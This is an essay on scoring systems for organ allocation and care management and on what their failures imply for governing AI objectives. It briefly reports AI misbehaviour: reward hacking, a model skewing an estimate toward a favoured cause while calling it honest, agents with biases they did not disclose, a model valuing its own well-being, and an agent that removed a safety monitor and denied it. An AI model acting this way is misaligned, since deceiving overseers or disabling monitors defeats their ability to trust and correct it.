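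OPTN's next plan reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and matched the rest to patients close to the donor's age. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross said in February 2011 that the best kidneys come from donors under 35 and that "nobody over the age of 50 will ever see one of those", according to Yee, in *Younger patients would get best organs under kidney transplant program*. There were also doubts about whether age matching was legal under the federal law against age discrimination, and OPTN dropped it too. It kept the rule for the best fifth, but that rule remained contentious, and Eidelson (2013) examined its legality in the Yale Law Journal.

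### The 2014 compromise

The rules that took effect in December 2014 use two scores. The Kidney Donor Profile Index estimates how soon a kidney is likely to fail, from facts about the donor such as age, weight and high blood pressure. A kidney at 20 percent or below is among the longest-lasting fifth. The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score ranks patients by how long they would live after a transplant, using only age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For someone on dialysis who is over 25 and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, it is:

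raw score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

Lower scores are better. After three years on dialysis, a 35-year-old scores 0.91 and a 60-year-old scores 2.08. Diabetes would raise the 35-year-old's score about as much as being 21 years older. OPTN converts the raw scores to percentiles, and patients in the best 20 percent get priority for kidneys in the best 20 percent. Other kidneys are allocated mostly by waiting time, with extra priority for people who are hard to match.

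The survival score estimates how long a patient would live after a transplant, while LYFT estimates how many years the transplant would add. Suppose Ana would live 12 years on dialysis or 30 with a transplant, and Ben would live 4 or 24. Ben would rank higher on years gained, with 20 to Ana's 18, but Ana would rank higher on survival after a transplant. The compromise therefore gave up some of the benefit that had justified the reform. Before the new rules took effect, OPTN's committee still estimated that they would add 8,380 years of life for each year's supply of kidneys.

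Ross's objection still applies to the best fifth of kidneys, since a 60-year-old can rarely score well enough to get priority for one. OPTN limited the damage by using the measure to decide fewer cases. It is now working on a replacement that would combine all the factors in one points total. OPTN (2025) describes how researchers at MIT helped its committee see how each choice of weights would affect patients before it picked any.

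### British livers and the five-year limit

Before 2018, British livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre picked a patient by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the service, introduced a national ranking for most livers from donors who have died by brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a difference between two predictions:

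score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

Suppose a 30-year-old would live exactly 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 60-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The gain depends on how many years the score counts:

| Years counted | Gain at age 30 | Gain at age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
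| 20 | 17 | 14 |
| No limit | 32 | 14 |

The 30-year-old gains more than twice as many years as the 60-year-old but gets half the score. Doubling the limit to ten years would still leave the 60-year-old ahead. In this example, the limit would have to be more than 17 years for the 30-year-old to score higher.

In practice, the ranking depends mainly on who would die soonest without a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so this half of the calculation hardly affects the ranking. In simulations published in 2024, the models predicted that older patients would live about 263 days without a transplant and younger ones 861, but that both would live about 1,600 days with one. The predicted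 gain was therefore roughly 1,340 days for older patients and 710 for younger ones. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission by seven patient groups, quotes the researchers' conclusion that some older patients who weren't ill enough to join the list would outrank younger patients in urgent need.

The designers set the limit at five years because they had five years of data. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had formally objected that the limit ignored most of what young people stood to gain. Though chosen for convenience, the limit works like an extreme age weight, because it counts years of life fully within the first five and ignores any after that.

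The result can reasonably be defended on the view that preventing a death matters equally at any age, which agencies with a single value of a statistical life hold. Someone with that view might well give the liver to whoever would die first without a transplant. But NHS Blood and Transplant had presented the score as a measure of benefit, and a much simpler score could have ranked patients by need.

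Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the old one. The figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* are less clear. Between 6 and 12 percent of patients, depending on the year, have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme. The pandemic makes those years hard to compare. The effect on younger patients is clearer. Before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than people over 60. By 2023 the gap was more than 200 days, according to a BBC report that TechInformed summarises.

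### When cancer improved a patient's prospects

Another fault in the score affected patients with liver cancer. In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This made them less likely to be offered a liver, because the models predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. The relative effect on predicted survival was about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

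As a result, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score in the first three years, excluding a break during the pandemic. They were 58 percent more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to separate models, built from different data, for patients with and without cancer. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible alone, so the mistake showed up only when somebody ran the same patient through both. According to a reply in The Lancet, cited in a reader's comment under their essay, people with cancer often have more stable livers. That may explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer on the list, but it can't justify predicting that a particular patient would live longer with a tumour than without it.

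NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 paper for its advisers, records that the scheme's monitoring committee was already worried about how few offers cancer patients were getting. The models dated from 2014. NHS Blood and Transplant reported that an attempt to update them had given "unexpected results", and in spring 2021 its advisers agreed to use more recent registrations, from 2013 to 2016, as the baseline. The service changed the estimates on 4 October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

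### The press, the review and the missing appeal

The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver, and her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the NHS to explain it, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She worked out the problem using a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who also signed the Lancet letter. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

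Narayanan and colleagues report that doctors could not override the score and that patients had no appeal. NHS Blood and Transplant's official record from June 2025 describes more human control. Patients can challenge the information the agency holds about them, and the agency promises a reasoned answer. The transplant centre also has the final say on whether to accept a liver. This lets a doctor turn down an offer but does not help a patient who never receives one.

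Doctors had more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which the service still sends to centres instead of named patients. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls them a lifeline for some patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. The charity wants centres to keep this freedom until a new national system proves fair.

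The scheme also sets aside a randomly chosen tenth of the livers in its main ranking for patients with conditions that the score handles badly. The British Liver Trust describes these conditions as lower priority, but some of them are miserable to live with. In a testimonial in the patient groups' submission, a 46-year-old describes an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible. A score based on survival doesn't count relief from that itch as a benefit. The groups want quality of life included, which would help such patients but could bring back the disability objection if a patient had another impairment that a new liver wouldn't cure.

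A formal review had produced a draft by September 2025. According to PSC Support, the review recommended a simpler score based on need, a calculator for patients, an immediate appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. It also found that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been implemented. In late 2025, ten years after the patient group's warning, NHS Blood and Transplant said its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review.

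### Cost as a stand-in for need

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The industry applies tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White ones.

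The software automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If the software had given equally sick patients equal scores, the Black share of the selected group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The developers had left race out of the data, but the software used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients got less care than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they cost $1,801 less a year. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a standard check would have found nothing wrong.

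Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three versions of the software on the same data, each to predict something different, and looked at the patients each put in the top 3 percent:

| What the software predicts | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent | 21.0 percent |
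| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent | 26.7 percent |

The developers could have defended any of these targets, but changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

Doctors could in principle correct the software's choices, because it also referred patients with scores in the top 45 percent to them, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot easily notice that a whole group's scores are too low.

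The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tested a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. It hoped to include this fix in a later version. A 2024 federal rule requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal health money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

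### Wrong values or wrong predictions?

| Fault | Who found it | Who could correct it | How long it took | What a patient could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys: older patients rank lower | Critics, before launch | OPTN | Six years from the 2008 proposal to the new rules | Comment on the proposals |
| Livers: younger patients rank lower | A patient group, before launch | NHS Blood and Transplant | Unfinished after ten years | Challenge their data, but not their priority |
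| Livers: cancer raises predicted survival | The monitoring committee saw the effect, and outside researchers published the cause | NHS Blood and Transplant | Four and a half years from launch to the new estimates | The same |
| Extra care: Black patients' need looks smaller | Outside researchers with a hospital's data | The manufacturer | A successful test by 2019 | Hope that a doctor noticed |

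Critics found both age problems before the software went live, which required only attention. OPTN changed its plan, but the British service didn't. OPTN had asked the public about the score itself and had a discrimination law to worry about. Its process was also slow. Narayanan and colleagues note that it took a decade, while a much worse system stayed in use. David Robinson, who interviewed the surgeon behind the American rules for a study described by Stanford HAI, later wrote a book about the process.

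A purely technical mistake can be fixed much faster, because nobody has to agree on what fairness requires. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas software in September 2019, it accidentally made an untested change to the liver scheme that altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. It removed the change after eight days.

Perfect predictions would fix some of these faults but not others, because better data can help only after somebody decides what the software should predict. They would have resolved the complaint about liver cancer, since nobody meant a tumour to count as a good sign. They would not have satisfied Ross, who objected to giving the best kidneys to the people with the most years ahead of them. Perfect predictions of cost would still have sent too little help to Black patients, and perfect predictions of five-year survival would still leave out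 the next 30 years of a young patient's life. In the last two cases, the developers had a reasonable aim but predicted something else because the data were easier to get.

That decision is still hard for livers. Counting a whole lifetime would help young patients but invite the objection that defeated LYFT. Ranking by need, as the draft review proposed, would avoid that objection, but in the earlier example it would still give the liver to the 60-year-old, who would die two years sooner without it. Young patients would gain more from the proposal to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, because the current models can rank a younger person below an older one whose liver is in better condition.

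## Which of these responses would work for AI systems with contested objectives?

Whether overrides, weights and vetoes would work on chatbots and AI agents depends partly on where those systems' objectives come from. The software that transplant services and hospitals used did one job, and somebody had deliberately chosen its target. Chatbots and AI agents do thousands of jobs, and their developers mostly never decided how they should weigh one person's life against another's.

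### How an AI system gets a score to pursue

Sometimes a designer writes the score directly. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points, which a boat earns by hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

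No such points exist for a good answer to a medical question. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a second system that predicts their choices by giving each answer a score:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A, the formula gives A a lead of about 0.4 points. Training pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, including the 40 percent who preferred B. The score doesn't show how strongly those people preferred B.

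Both kinds of score are proxies, and pursuing a proxy too hard can worsen the thing it is meant to measure. Suppose software plans 100 hours of a clinic's time and earns points for patients' answers to a health questionnaire. An hour of treatment improves patients' health by one unit and raises the score by one point. An hour of coaching patients to give better answers raises the score by three points but doesn't improve their health. The software will do some good if it can only reschedule treatments, but if it discovers coaching, it will spend all 100 hours on it, and the score will rise from 100 points to 300 while the health gain falls from 100 units to zero.

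Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the curve was roughly:

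true quality = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10, while the score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more data delay the decline. The experiment was artificial because no person judged the final answers, but it is direct evidence that a score can keep improving after the thing it measures has started to get worse.

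### What language models seem to pay for a life

A reward model doesn't tell anyone what the finished system prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer that from choices, much as economists infer the VSL from wages. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to predict the answers as closely as possible:

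chance of choosing X over Y = Φ((μX − μY) ÷ √(σX² + σY²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two options with equal averages each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The formula fitted the larger models' choices well. Those choices formed a cycle (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in under 1 percent of the sampled triples.

For trade-offs between lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved in each country and fitted a curve:

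utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In another test, which measured well-being in QALYs, GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

The ten-to-one figure may exaggerate how strongly the model prefers one country to another. Because utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds only as much utility as saving 10 instead of one. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in b ÷ a), so a small a turns a slight preference into a huge ratio. A model whose answers depended on the country in each question but little on the numbers would have a small a. Agencies instead use a constant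 VSL, so the hundredth death prevented is worth as much as the first.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, criticised the forced choice instead. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which made it lean one way, but always chose "no preference" when a five-point scale offered that as the midpoint. They averaged the ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the method produced much of the apparent bias.

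A slight nationality bias can still do harm even if it disappears when the model is allowed to abstain. Any developer would train a model to answer "no preference" about nationality, but a dispatch system with one ambulance has to send it somewhere, and the bias could then decide who gets it.

A model's choices also depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death and adding one year of life in each of seven regions, which are rough equivalents of the VSL and the VSLY. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, but the exchange rates did. In the median comparison, the rate at which a model exchanged money for a life was 1.89 times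 as high in one setting as in another. Across all pairs of outcomes, the median ratio was 2.47.

In one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay, but in none of them when it was a news article.

A factor of 1.89 is slightly smaller than the gap between the Department of Transportation's value for a life and the EPA's at the start of 2008. Both agencies had published their figures, so critics could compare them, but people who use a language model to draft a policy memo don't learn the value of a life the memo implies.

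Simple rewording seems to matter less, although the results vary. When Trhlik and colleagues tested one model, changing the task significantly shifted 37 percent of comparisons of countries, while paraphrasing shifted 10 percent. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording moderately changed what models reported about their own values but barely changed decisions in which they applied values. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for features such as a view, and got broadly similar results in Hong Kong and US dollars. But *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) tested how much compensation five models accept for people's time in different countries, and found that three models' answers changed substantially with the wording. One model gave nearly the same answer for every country under one wording and clearly different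 answers by continent under two others.

### Do these preferences affect what a model does?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) doubt that AI models' preferences work like goals. They confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, which predicted 94 percent of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. If the preferences worked like goals, a model should write better for an outcome it had ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the writing for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, since they preferred the writing of models urged to try harder in 76.8 percent of comparisons.

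This is good evidence against treating the inferred rates as hidden goals that drive everything a model does. It is less reassuring about allocation, because a model that ranks patients is already making the allocation decision and doesn't need any motivation to favour one of them.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a model's apparent values affect its answers. The researchers asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of the model's reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 52.6, 48 and 41 million before a final answer of 36 million, and is repeatedly described as honest.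 A Qwen model given a similar bet wrote openly that it should aim for the good cause.

The researchers also asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labeled with the names of more capable models and mostly didn't mention it. Betley and colleagues say that many of the biases are small and that they didn't test high-stakes decisions. Still, a weight that affects the answer but doesn't appear in the explanation is a problem for anyone hoping to supervise the system by reading its explanations.

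### Is an AI's objective like a regulator's number?

Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller argue in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020) that policymakers often keep a coalition together by leaving their aims vague. A machine-learning system needs a definite objective, so building one can expose a trade-off that officials had avoided stating. This fits what happened in Oregon, where the commissioners dropped their formula after seeing what it implied in the first computed list.

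The argument applies much better to a transplant score than to a language model. OpenAI never had to state how many American lives equal one Japanese life to train GPT-4o. It trained the model to predict the next word and to produce answers people prefer. Those objectives are explicit, but they don't specify the trade-offs that policymakers argue over.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI's objective to an employment contract, which can't cover everything. If a company rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room and somebody puts a vase in the way, the robot will knock it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. On this view, better wording will never be enough, and AI systems need something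 to fill the gaps in their objectives, as courts and customs do for contracts. NICE's committees do this for the QALY when they consider benefits that it leaves out.

A third comparison is with voting. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers who train on many people's judgements are already combining conflicting preferences, and should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine them. Suppose three equal groups rank three treatments as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each treatment a single score, and the scores that best fit these preferences are all equal. A developer could take this to mean that people are indifferent, although everyone has a clear favourite.

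Social choice theory can't establish which rule for combining preferences is right, but it can show which desirable properties each rule lacks. Developers who used it would at least have to choose a rule deliberately, as NICE did when it decided to use whichever measure of severity gives the higher weight.

These arguments are conceptual and don't test whether an agency's remedy would work on a machine. The best evidence on that comes from the software that hospitals and transplant services already use and from the experiments on language models.

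### Human review and appeal

A reviewer of an AI system's decisions may have minutes for each one, whereas NICE's committees have months. Suppose an insurer's system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. One person can review 48 decisions in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take about 2,100 reviewers, and checking 1 percent would take 21. If the system wrongs one person in a thousand, it wrongs about 100 people a day, and the 1 percent sample would include about one of them.

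The reviewer also has to recognise the error. Doctors who reviewed the hospital software's choices one patient at a time corrected very little of its bias against Black patients. The giraffe experiment suggests that reading a language model's reasoning might not help much either, because the reasoning in that experiment included a claim that the answer was unbiased.

Betley and colleagues found the bias by changing one irrelevant detail, running the same question many times and comparing the averages. An agency could do the same with nationality, age or disability before using a system with real patients, and repeat the test for every task it gives the system. Running these tests is a much better use of reviewers' time than approving decisions one by one. The agency would need access to the system and some idea of which detail to change.

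Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, people who oversee a high-risk system, such as software that decides who is eligible for public health care, must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and must know about the tendency to trust machines too much. The Act, which takes effect in stages, also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on such systems. This would have helped British liver patients, who struggled even to learn how the score worked. When a system uses a simple formula, the calculation can serve as the explanation, but a company can give a fluent explanation of a language model's output that omits the factors that determined it.

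A second opinion from another company's model may help less than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, their preferences became more alike. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that 20 models had similar preferences among questions and work tasks.

Discretion in AI companies' own rules can also differ from an override at NICE, which lets people depart from the number. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for the model itself to exercise judgement where its instructions run out. The new version is also meant to limit this freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes passages telling the model to point out what a user may have overlooked but not to act on its own prediction of what the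 user would eventually decide. The model must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

Microsoft's draft code for its models likewise puts human control ahead of finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). These rules would keep an override possible, but they don't ensure that anyone will notice when one is needed.

### Published priorities

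Equity weights carry over easily if a designer writes the score. A transplant service can publish how many points a patient gets for waiting time or medical need, and change them after a consultation. The software will then apply exactly those points, just as NICE applies its multiplier of 1.7.

A language model has no such number to change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a few hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and many defaults, which users or the businesses that build on the model can change. This structure is closer to Oregon's categories than to an equity weight, because no amount of benefit to a user is supposed to outweigh a hard rule.

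The October version arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz points out that these values frequently conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. NICE publishes how much more it will pay for a QALY if the patient is severely ill, but there is no published equivalent for how much harm GPT should risk to respect a user's choice.

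Publishing a priority also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind the document or accidentally teach something else, training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) similarly says that the company uses the document in training but that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

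Some AI preferences don't come from any document. *AI Revealed Preferences* suggests that many of the preferences it found aren't easily explained by the objectives developers trained for, and a company can't publish a weight that it doesn't know about.

Developers may be able to change an AI system's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a synthetic citizens' assembly, built from profiles in US census data, and found that this reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. The result shows that developers can shift these preferences, at least on the questions they test. It provides little evidence of whether the public would accept the new preferences, because no real citizens deliberated. Unlike census profiles, real people can change their minds as they learn more, as some of NICE's participants did.

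Publishing a target is still useful when training is imperfect. OpenAI says that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that it has made many changes after public feedback. Campaigners for the breast cancer drug Enhertu used NICE's cut-offs in the same way. To get the full benefit, a developer would also have to publish what the trained model does when values conflict, measured across a range of tasks. OpenAI has made a start by releasing tests with examples for most of the Spec's claims. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write these documents, let alone check them.

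### Legal bans

A law can ban a use of AI or ban a criterion that an AI uses to make decisions, and the first is much easier to enforce. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It also bans companies from selling software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector can find out whether an employer has bought such software without knowing anything about its weights.

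Bans on criteria have a worse record. The hospital software excluded race but used cost, which carried much of the same information. After the federal government made Oregon discard its survey of disabilities, about 85 percent of the treatments kept almost the same rank. Excluding a criterion is even harder with a language model. Deleting the patient's nationality from a form won't remove it if the model can infer it from a name, a language or a postcode, and nobody can delete what the model has already learned about countries.

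A law could instead ban the result. For example, it could say that changing only a patient's disability must not lower the patient's place in the queue, and require the developer to test for this. Researchers exposed the fault in the British liver score in roughly this way, by adding cancer to simulated patients' records.

But somebody would still have to decide which results are unjustified. If a disability makes an operation more likely to fail, a hospital may have a good reason to treat the two patients differently. The QALY trap would remain even if a computer did the ranking, and a vaguely worded ban could stop a developer from valuing a cure at all, as the federal objections nearly did in Oregon.

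The case for banning particular uses therefore rests on something observable. The claim that bans on criteria would fail in language models is partly an inference from older, simpler software, although evidence of hidden preferences makes it more plausible.

### A measure that its user tries to beat

People exploit official measures too, as drug companies seem to do with NICE's threshold. But those companies are separate from the committee that assesses their drugs, and NICE's own staff aren't working to raise the QALY total without making anyone healthier.

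Training does something similar. It tries many small changes to a system and keeps those that raise the score, whether they improve the answers or exploit a gap in the scoring. The boat race and the reward-model experiments show this. So a crude measure can be good enough for officials and still be dangerous as a training target. An official who sees that coaching patients is the easiest way to raise the questionnaire score will probably refuse to do it, and a colleague, a newspaper or a court can question the official's decision. If software finds a similar shortcut in training, somebody else has to notice it.

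Equity weights could make this worse. If a system's reward is 1.7 times as high for patients above a severity cut-off, training will encourage it to classify more patients as severely ill. A sliding scale would remove the jump but not the reward for exaggerating severity. It would be safer to have someone else determine severity, so that the system can't affect its own equity weight. This recommendation is an extrapolation from games and chatbots to hospitals, but following it would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary.

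### Who can change the objective?

Particular people or agencies were responsible for the government measures, and others could challenge them, whether or not the channels for doing so worked well. Congress barred values that differ by age, a minister had to answer for NICE's new threshold, and campaigners could go to court.

The company OpenAI writes the Model Spec. Anyone there can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that use its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. People who are affected by the model's answers but don't use it, such as a patient whose insurer does, have none of this control. They appear only among the people whose circumstances the model should consider.

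OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed three goals, one of which was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI was at least candid about this. Health agencies also worry about lawsuits, but they have a legal duty to the public that they can't rewrite.

Outsiders can follow changes to the Spec. Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and found that a rule about controlling side effects had moved from the level nobody can override to one that users can override. OpenAI listed the move in its changelog, and it may make little practical difference. But OpenAI says that the Spec doesn't describe all of its training or every internal policy, and outsiders can't inspect what it leaves out. A reader may therefore know a rule without knowing the reward used to teach it to the model.

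Government could narrow this gap when it is the customer. A health service that buys a system for ranking patients can use the contract to require access for outside testers, notice of changes and a right of appeal. It has much less power over what a chatbot tells a patient at home. This argument is based on how procurement works in general, and the British liver scheme is a reason not to rely on it, because a public body owned that score and still took years to respond.

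### Are explicit objectives safer than judgement?

Some people would draw the opposite lesson and rely more on numbers. They would argue that overrides let bias back in, that vague values can justify almost anything, and that the best protection is an explicit objective that a system applies the same way every time.

The findings about context support this view. Suppose a government uses a language model to assess two grant programmes, and the framing of the tasks leads the model to value a prevented death at $10 million in one and $18.9 million in the other. The government will then reject a project in the first programme that prevents deaths for $11 million each, and fund one in the second that prevents them for $18 million each. Moving $198 million from the second project to the first would prevent 18 deaths instead of 11. *AI Revealed Preferences* also raises the security concern that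 someone could exploit a system's unstable preferences by offering it a series of trades that are each acceptable but together leave it worse off.

Discretion also has a poor record of correcting errors in the cases where anyone has measured it. A fixed formula is easier to test than a committee or a language model, because it always gives the same answer for the same patient data.

But applying one objective consistently repeats any mistake in it everywhere, as happened with the liver score. An explicit objective also gives a model a definite target to exploit in training. OpenAI responds that, on disputed questions of ethics and values, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It argues that a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" would leave those choices to the model, where nobody could debate them.

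OpenAI therefore wants explicit rules, but it doesn't want its models to maximise the good that the rules are for. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. A developer can state its priorities precisely without training a system to maximise a total, although the argument for numbers tends to treat the two as the same thing.

A health service could treat the QALY in the same way. It could have a system recommend treatments under published rules, and calculate the QALYs gained, the deaths prevented and the effects on disabled patients only afterwards, without using those totals in training. The reward-model experiments suggest that a total is a more trustworthy check on a system that hasn't learned to raise it. The service would have to avoid retraining the system whenever the totals looked bad, because after enough rounds the system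 would learn to optimise them.
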